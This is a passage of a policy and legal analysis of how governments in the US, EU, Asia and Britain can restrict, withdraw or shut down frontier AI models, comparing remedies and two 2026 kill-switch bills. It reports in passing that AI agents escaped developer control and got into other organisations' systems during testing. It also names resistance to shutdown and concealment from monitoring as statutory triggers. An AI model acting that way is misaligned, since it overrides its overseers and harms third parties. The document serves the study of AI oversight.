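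A developer could be held responsible for injury caused by criminals who misuse its model. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company responsible when fraudsters used its software to create cheques on other people's accounts. The company knew about the abuse but ran the service without adequate safeguards.

The FTC can also get an AI system withdrawn. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled an FTC case by accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. Full cases can take years, but the FTC can ask a federal court for a temporary injunction against a company that is breaking the law or about to, so in principle it could act before a release. It would need evidence strong enough to persuade a judge, and the developer could contest that evidence.

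Product-safety agencies have stronger powers over AI inside certain physical products. Car safety regulators can order recalls, and the Food and Drug Administration can act against unsafe medical devices. The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees many household goods, but the law defines these as "articles", so a general-purpose model on a remote server probably does not qualify. A safety regulator could therefore recall a dangerous AI-controlled car far more easily than it could withdraw the model behind a chatbot.

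### Procurement

The government can also refuse to buy a model and, in some cases, make its contractors stop using it. Agencies can do this quickly and without finding that the model is dangerous to the public. This can severely harm a developer that depends on government business, but the public can still use the model.

Courts have disagreed about how far this power extends. In August 2026, a California judge ruled that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider.

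### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to approve or block a release.

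New York came closer to creating such a power. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that replaced the ban with duties much like California's, although developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier developers.

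A state attorney general who wanted to stop a release would therefore probably have to sue under general consumer-protection law and ask a judge for an injunction. Such a suit could work against a developer that lied about its safeguards. It would be slow or uncertain in most other cases, and an order might cover only that state's users. The developer could comply by blocking those users, which is easier than checking nationality.

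Laws that only require disclosure also face legal risks. According to another article in Lawfare, courts used to review factual disclosure requirements fairly leniently, but this became less certain after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centres. Developers could use that ruling to challenge what states make them publish.

### The major questions doctrine

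Even when a statute seems to cover an override, the courts may require clearer permission from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation before it uses a vague or old law to decide a matter of great economic or political importance.

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court struck down the sweeping tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The ruling showed that even an emergency statute about foreign trade has limits. But the justices disagreed in their reasoning, and *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) describes the future of the major questions doctrine as far from settled.

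A challenger could argue that the doctrine applies to the June letter. Commerce claimed authority over the use of a fast-growing technology while Congress was considering whether to grant that authority, and it contradicted years of its own guidance. If answering a prompt is an export, nearly every US cloud service with foreign customers could need licences to serve some of them.

Commerce has a stronger legal position than the president had in the tariff case, though, because the Export Control Reform Act expressly covers emerging technology and letters to individual companies, whereas IEEPA does not mention tariffs. The June order also applied to only two models, for less than three weeks. A court could therefore accept a short order about a specific danger but use the doctrine to reject a permanent de facto licensing system based on the same statutory text.

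### Prior restraint and protected speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance, is unconstitutional. The government can sometimes overcome this presumption when publication would cause grave and immediate harm.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government briefly stopped *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had put the explanation together from interviews and unclassified material, but the government argued that it was still secret under the Atomic Energy Act. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication in March. He thought the article could help a country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, although he did not think it would let just anyone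 build one. He also thought that wrongly allowing publication might do irreversible harm.

Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so it is weak precedent. The case still shows that a judge may stop the publication of technical information when the possible harm is catastrophic, and that such an order becomes pointless once someone else publishes the information.

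The government was less successful in the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, as he would to sell weapons abroad. He sued with the help of the digital rights group EFF, and a district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech.

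Responsibility for encryption exports then moved to the Commerce Department, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 against its licensing rules. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or adequate court review. The June letter had much the same features. But the full Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000 before any new ruling. The panel's reasoning is therefore influential but not binding, and its ruling covered only source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas.

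EFF argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases the argument on the established rights of people to receive information whatever its source and of companies to make editorial choices. In Barthold's view, those choices include how a developer selects training data and shapes a model's safeguards.

The Supreme Court may not agree. In the 2024 NetChoice cases on state social media laws, almost every justice expressed doubt that the use of AI tools was protected speech in that setting, according to Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*. In January 2025 the Court also upheld an act of Congress that barred TikTok from US platforms unless its Chinese owner sold it (The Nation, 2025). That ruling suggests that a specific law with a security purpose can survive even when it affects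 the speech of millions.

An order is easiest to defend in court when it restricts what a model does rather than the ideas it conveys. Officials could more easily defend a rule against producing working exploits for strangers than a ban on every answer from a model that people also use to write essays and study history. Clear criteria, a deadline and quick access to a judge would also help, because the Ninth Circuit panel ruled against the encryption rules for lacking them.

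### Why open weights are the hardest case

Publishing weights is easier to describe as an export than answering a prompt is, because anyone abroad can download the technology. But the export regulations exclude information and software that are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and a developer would argue that its planned release fits this exclusion. BIS could send a letter while the weights were still private, but it would then have to defend an order whose only purpose was to stop publication.

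An order against releasing open weights would be close to the facts of *Progressive* and *Bernstein*, because the government would be telling someone not to publish. With a hosted model, it is restricting a service. The government's best reply is that weights resemble object code more than source code, since nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. But researchers do study and modify weights, and a court might find that publishing them communicates something to those researchers. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

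Timing makes the legal problem worse. Officials have to go to court, or send a letter, before publication, when nobody outside the company has used the model and the government is likely to have little evidence of harm. Courts demand the strongest evidence for a prior restraint. US agencies also have little power over a foreign developer such as Moonshot, which can publish equivalent weights from China.

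### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One lawsuit could have tested the June letter. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

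Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyers discussed the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026). The case ended without a ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export, so Commerce could use the same theory again.

Short-lived orders can easily escape review because federal courts generally decide only live disputes. The government used this rule in a long fight over online files for 3D-printed guns. In 2021 the plaintiffs asked a Texas court for an injunction, but before it ruled, the government argued that their claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, 2023).

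Courts make exceptions for disputes that are likely to recur and for officials who stop a practice only to avoid a judgment. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But it had its product back, and it would have had to pay to pursue a ruling that mainly benefited others. Anthropic had more at stake, but it needed the department's goodwill for its next release.

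### The powers compared

The table describes how each power would apply to a frontier model. Where the law is untested, the entries give the most likely reading.

| Power | Speed | Reach | Evidence required | Right of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control by is-informed letter | Hours | Hosted models: foreign users only, and disputed. Unreleased models: foreign staff. Open weights: only before publication, and doubtful | An official finding of "unacceptable risk" under 744.22, with no set standard of proof | No hearing. Court review mainly limited to constitutional claims and clear excess of authority |
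| IEEPA | Same day, once the president has declared an emergency | Dealings with foreigners, except informational materials | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Court challenge, usually after the order takes effect |
| Defense Production Act | Days to weeks | Information about any model, including unreleased ones. No clear power to stop a release | A link to national defence | Court challenge |
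| FTC consumer protection | Days to weeks for a temporary injunction, often years for a full case | Hosted models and possibly planned releases. Cannot recall published weights | Evidence of a deceptive practice, or of likely harm that outweighs the benefits | A judge decides on any injunction, and the developer can appeal |
| Product-safety law | Days to months | AI inside cars, medical devices and similar products. Doubtful for general-purpose models | A defect or safety risk | Agency procedures, then the courts |
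| Procurement | Days | Use by the government and some contractors | Depends on the contract or statute | Court challenge |
| California and New York frontier laws | Months for penalties | Large developers' frameworks, reports and incidents. No power to block a release | A breach of the law's duties | State courts |

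## Powers and orders in Europe, Asia and the United Kingdom

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a statute that lets officials take a general-purpose AI model off the market. So far the European Commission has publicly used only the statute's mildest powers. The orders that stopped AI services in Europe and Asia came from data-protection and communications regulators, who relied on older laws. China reviews chatbots before public launch, while Britain has no power specific to frontier models.

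### The three steps in the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market (a "provider"), wherever it is based. The Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office.

The Commission can start by requesting the technical documentation that providers have to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance (*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act). It has to state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the provider of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

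If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office an alert.

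The Commission's access rights are much stronger than those of CAISI, which depends on voluntary agreements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, provides for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Testers can get every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do. It can appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they had with a provider in the previous 12 months.

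The third power, in *Article 93*, lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Oddly, a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably still expect strong evidence for the harsher remedy.

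Before making any of these requests, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. In a case like Fable 5, officials could have used this process to require a new classifier by a set date while the model stayed on sale.

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The request is therefore an override. But a company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of at most €600 million, and might prefer to pay if the model earned much more than that.

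### Urgent measures and the provider's rights

The Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. Under the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can keep a model off the market. To order them, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning one that the evidence supports at first sight.

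The Commission has to identify an infringement, not just a danger. This requirement may matter little in practice, because providers of the most capable models have a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider that knew of a serious jailbreak and did nothing would probably be in breach. An order would be harder to justify against a provider that had taken every reasonable precaution and still had a dangerous model.

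The interim power also has a legal weakness. It appears in a regulation the Commission adopted to fill in procedural details, whereas Article 93 mentions only requests. A provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature never granted. The regulation also sets no maximum length for interim measures.

Providers have more procedural rights than Anthropic had in June. The provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the safeguards of a 2019 EU regulation on product checks. Under these, authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for comments. In an urgent case they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

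Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can then see the evidence, although only its outside lawyers and experts can read the unredacted documents. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company could probably also ask the EU courts to annul or suspend a withdrawal request, but the Commission might argue that a "request" is not a binding decision that a court can review.

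### The Digital Omnibus and the first requests

Providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect a few days earlier, left Articles 91 to 93 unchanged but gave the AI Office more powers over AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, and for AI built into very large online platforms or search engines. For these systems, the office can carry out inspections, make commitments binding and impose fines and daily penalties. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI for law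 enforcement, border management and the courts.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

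The Commission then raised the possibility of stronger action on 11 September, when a spokesperson, asked about OpenAI's escaped agents, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents got into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

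Those incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts them outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, Europe has the same gap as a US law that applies only once a model is released. The Commission could still ask whether the incidents revealed risks in models that the companies were already selling in Europe.

By late November the Commission was still asking questions, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission had not announced any of these measures against a general-purpose model.

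The AI Office's caution is partly deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical dialogue the office's "first tool of choice". Limited staffing may be another reason. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. That is slightly more than CAISI's entire staff, but the unit also has to check compliance with the Act.

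### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, stopped a major chatbot more than three years before the Commission had the power to do so. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets regulators temporarily or permanently limit the use of personal data.

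The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information about real people. Ten days before the order, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The order did not ban ChatGPT by name, but OpenAI could not run the service without processing data, so it blocked access from Italy.

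On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI wrote a fuller privacy notice, let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, created a way to request the deletion of false information, and added an age check. It restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after withdrawing it. The Garante gave OpenAI until the autumn to introduce stronger age verification. The full investigation lasted until December 2024 and ended in a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

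Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT let economists measure how losing an AI tool affects programmers' output. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected hourly data on the coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in output in Italy with those in other European countries that kept ChatGPT. Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

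They attribute the recovery to people finding ways around the block. To test this, they built a comparison from other countries' data, weighted to match Italy before the ban. After the ban, Google searches for tools that bypass censorship rose significantly above the comparison level in Italy, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

The drop in output is less certain than the large average loss in the first study suggests. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two economists, used daily data on the quantity and quality of code from more than 36,000 GitHub users and found mixed results. In the short term after losing ChatGPT, less experienced users in Italy produced more and better code, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. Code on GitHub is also only a small part of what people used ChatGPT for.

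The evidence on circumvention matters more for a security order. If ordinary programmers could get around a national block within days, a criminal seeking a dangerous model could too. In the cost test, this reduces s, the share of harm that an order prevents, while law-abiding users still bear most of the cost. A national block works better when the problem is how a company treats its users, because the company has to change its conduct to get them back.

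The Garante moved even faster against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two companies behind the service what data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to reply. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer completely inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, again under the GDPR. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

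This order had much less influence than the one against OpenAI. DeepSeek disputed that the law applied to it, so the Garante had less leverage. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so anyone in Italy could still download them and run the model without sending data to China. Running the model this way avoided the privacy problem, but it would not have helped if the model itself had been dangerous.

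South Korea got more from DeepSeek with a milder measure. On the advice of the country's privacy regulator, the company suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025, but existing users kept access. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data abroad without users' consent, including the text of their prompts. DeepSeek stopped transferring the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

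### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Around the New Year of 2026, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that the chatbot had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

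Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under its rules on prohibited online content. Malaysia blocked it a day later. Its communications regulator had sent X two notices that month and said the company had relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines also blocked Grok briefly.

X had limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January, but subscribers could still create abusive images. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. Malaysia checked the new safeguards and restored access on 23 January, after a 12-day block. Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February, after 22 days.

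These orders meet the conditions for an override better than the June order against Anthropic. The harm had already happened, officials could see it on a public website without access to the model, and X had been slow to fix it. The orders' main weakness was that both countries blocked all of Grok when the danger came from its image tool. They may have had little choice, since a country can block a website by itself but needs the company's help to switch off one feature.

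Elsewhere, regulators investigated but left the service available. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. These investigations were slower than the blocks, but regulators could use them to examine how X had assessed the risk before launching the feature.

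The EU then changed the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The bans cover selling and using such systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the rule on intimate images extends to realistic video and audio. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal.

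Grok runs on its owner's model inside a very large platform, so the AI Office should be responsible for enforcing the bans against it. Many "nudification" apps come from small companies that use somebody else's model, and national authorities have to enforce the bans against those. By March 2026, only eight member states had reported setting up a single contact point for AI supervision (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), so enforcement against these apps may be uneven.

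### China's review before launch

China has the main standing system that requires approval before release. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have required a security assessment and a filing for any service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes nearly every general-purpose chatbot. The developer tests its own model and applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can run further tests before sending the application to the national office.

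A technical standard published in February 2024 lists 31 risks that the developer has to test for. They begin with content that violates "core socialist values" and include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable.

The developer must also test that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer, which includes questions about Chinese politics and history. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. A limit on wrongful refusals would also be useful in a safety rule.

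The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect, but it had been preparing the launch for months. Smaller companies have waited longer. An employee of one such company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and needed months of guesswork to pass. By the end of 2024, the authorities had accepted filings for 302 services.

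The system works partly as political censorship. Models must avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and criticism of Xi Jinping. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's model 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. Training data may account for some of the difference, because Chinese developers collect text from China's censored internet.

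The review is much less useful against the dangers that worried US officials in 2026. It mainly checks what a chatbot tells the Chinese public, rather than whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It also does not apply to research or to services not open to the public in China, so a developer can publish weights for users abroad without passing it. China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch, but it provides little evidence that such a review would catch a catastrophic risk.

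### What Britain can do without a statute

No British law lets a minister delay or withdraw a frontier model because it is dangerous. The AI Security Institute can ask for changes after its voluntary tests, but it cannot penalize a developer that refuses.

British regulators can act when a model breaks another law. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a service up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to order internet providers to block it. But Ofcom pointed out during the Grok affair that the Act does not cover every chatbot, and can exclude one that only talks to its user, without searching the web or letting people share content. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap for illegal content, but this change would still not cover a model that helps an attacker in private.

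The Information Commissioner's Office can order a company to stop using personal data, as the Garante did in Italy. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat that was popular with teenagers. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering My AI in Britain until it had properly assessed the risks. My AI stayed available throughout the case, which the regulator closed in May 2024 after Snap carried out a more thorough assessment.

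Ministers can also block some sales of companies and technology under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. This could stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a British AI company, but it would not prevent the company from releasing a model to the public.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Evidence | Scope | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Probably weeks to months. Interim measures could be faster, but are untested | A likely breach for interim measures. Serious concern after an evaluation for compulsory mitigation | General-purpose models on the EU market. Testing before release is disputed | Reasons and a hearing, then the EU courts |
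| Data-protection orders | Two days against DeepSeek | A likely breach of privacy law | Services that process personal data. Cannot reach published weights | National courts |
| Indonesian and Malaysian blocks | About a week or two after the abuse became widely known | Visible illegal content | A whole service inside one country | National courts, usually after the block |
| China's filing system | Often months, before launch | The developer has to show that the model passes | Services open to the public in mainland China | Little practical chance to challenge a refusal |
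| United Kingdom | Immediate requests, but months for most investigations | None for a request. A breach of online-safety or privacy law for an order | Particular services and uses, not frontier models as such | Tribunals and courts for orders |

If the AI Office received a report like Amazon's about a model on sale in Europe, it could demand access to the model with its safeguards switched off and compare it with rival models. To suspend the model in the meantime, the Commission would have to explain which duty the provider had probably broken, and the company could answer with its own tests. This process would be fairer than the one Anthropic had in June, but the AI Office would need to do the work in days, which it has never publicly done.

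The Garante could act so quickly because it only had to show that OpenAI had probably broken privacy rules, not that ChatGPT was dangerous. Officials who fear a model for other reasons may be tempted to use privacy law too. The company could then satisfy them by rewriting its privacy notice, and release the model again without reducing the danger.

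## Choosing the remedy, writing the order and lifting it

Officials with good evidence and clear legal authority can still write a bad order. They have to decide how much to restrict, tell the developer exactly what to do, and set the conditions for ending the restriction. The June letter specified whom Anthropic had to cut off, but by the company's account it did not describe the danger in enough detail to show what would fix it.

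### A ladder of remedies

Rasser proposes matching each finding to a remedy of similar severity, so that officials have options between doing nothing and switching a model off. For example, a narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring, and an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order. But an emergency order could suspend customers' access or shut the model down. Treating these as separate remedies gives five remedies in order of severity.

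The mildest remedy is to make the developer patch the safeguard and watch for further abuse while the model stays on sale. This suits a jailbreak that testers have reproduced but that adds little to what attackers can already do. The patch will also block some legitimate requests. If a model gets 10 million coding requests a day and a new classifier raises the share wrongly blocked from 1 to 3 per cent, an extra 200,000 legitimate requests would fail every day. Officials can check compliance by trying the original prompts and reworded versions on the live product.

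If a model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, officials can allow its release on conditions. The developer might have to keep logs for a set period, limit how many requests each account can send, or switch off one capability, such as writing exploits. Request limits work well against attacks that need thousands of queries, but poorly when a single answer is dangerous. Customers lose some privacy and speed under these conditions. An inspector can check the logging by sending test requests and asking the developer to find them in its logs.

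Restricted access suits a highly dangerous capability whose safeguards people can bypass. The developer then relies on knowing its customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Everyone else loses access to the model, including small security firms that may need it as much as the approved firms do. Officials can check compliance by comparing the list of approved customers with usage records, trying to sign up as an unapproved customer, and checking that approved customers are not reselling access.

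A temporary suspension cuts off all customers but lets the developer's staff keep running the model to study and repair it. It is justified when the danger is serious, milder steps would leave most of the danger in place, and a fix or a test result is likely soon. Customers lose whatever they have built on the model. Compliance is easy to check because testers can send requests through the app, the API and each cloud partner.

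An emergency shutdown stops the model everywhere, including inside the company. It makes sense only when running the model is itself dangerous, as when agents have escaped their developer's control. It disrupts users at least as much as a suspension does, and it also stops engineers from using the model to find the fault. Officials cannot confirm a shutdown from outside, so they would need to inspect the servers and their records.

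Officials should choose the mildest remedy that would prevent most of the harm, and move to a stricter one if it fails. They also have to consider how each remedy affects particular users, because restricted access is no milder than a suspension for a company left off the approved list.

### Two bills of July 2026

The first discussion draft of a leading House bill on frontier AI, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), relied on transparency rules and outside audits and had no section on emergency orders. It was dated 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic. It counted a model's help with biological or nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk, but not help with cyber weapons. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too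 little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds cyber weapons to the definition, and section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders.

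A second bipartisan bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also require large developers to maintain a working way to shut down their systems.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
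|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developed with computing worth more than $100 million, by companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. No threshold for loss of control, resistance to shutdown or concealment from monitoring |
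| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final order, renewable | None |
| Challenge within the department | Hearing and decision within 30 days of an application, with the burden of proof on the government | Petition within 48 hours and a decision within five days, with silence counting as refusal |
| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, once there is a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
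| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If there were no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a written finding, with facts and reasons, and issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

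Every order must name the models, describe what creates the risk, set a timetable and state the conditions for lifting it. If a fix by the developer could remove the risk, the order must describe the fix. An order can be limited to certain users, uses or channels, so officials could restrict exploit-writing without restricting the model's other uses. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

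The developer has less protection during the first 45 days. It can bring constitutional claims immediately, but no court can review a provisional order on other grounds until a final order exists. The Secretary must send provisional orders to congressional committees within three days but need not publish them. An officer chosen by the Secretary can conduct the hearing. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the bill makes no exception for classified intelligence. This is fair to the developer, but it might lead a Secretary with strong secret evidence to rely on weaker public evidence instead.

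The bill also does little to ensure that experts test the claim. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods that bear on the finding, so a Secretary who has published none can skip it. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot block an order. For the largest developers, outside auditors provide some expertise. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

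Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could avoid the section by giving a different reason. The June letter relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and Commerce could argue that the danger that rule covers is real even if it isn't catastrophic.

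The AI Kill Switch Act has better rules for carrying out an order. The developer must preserve the model's weights and usage data, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must then verify compliance through an audit, usage data, an inspection or another forensic review.

It protects the developer less, although it allows earlier access to a court. An order has no expiry date and does not have to include conditions for ending it. A petition does not pause the order, and the department can reject the petition by ignoring it for five days. Three of the four kinds of covered incident require no injury or loss. One of them is a system hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism, which is a low threshold for a power that includes complete shutdown. The main limit on this power is the requirement that the response be proportionate.

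### Newer proposals and where they stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, with added language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Saxena reported on 17 September that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

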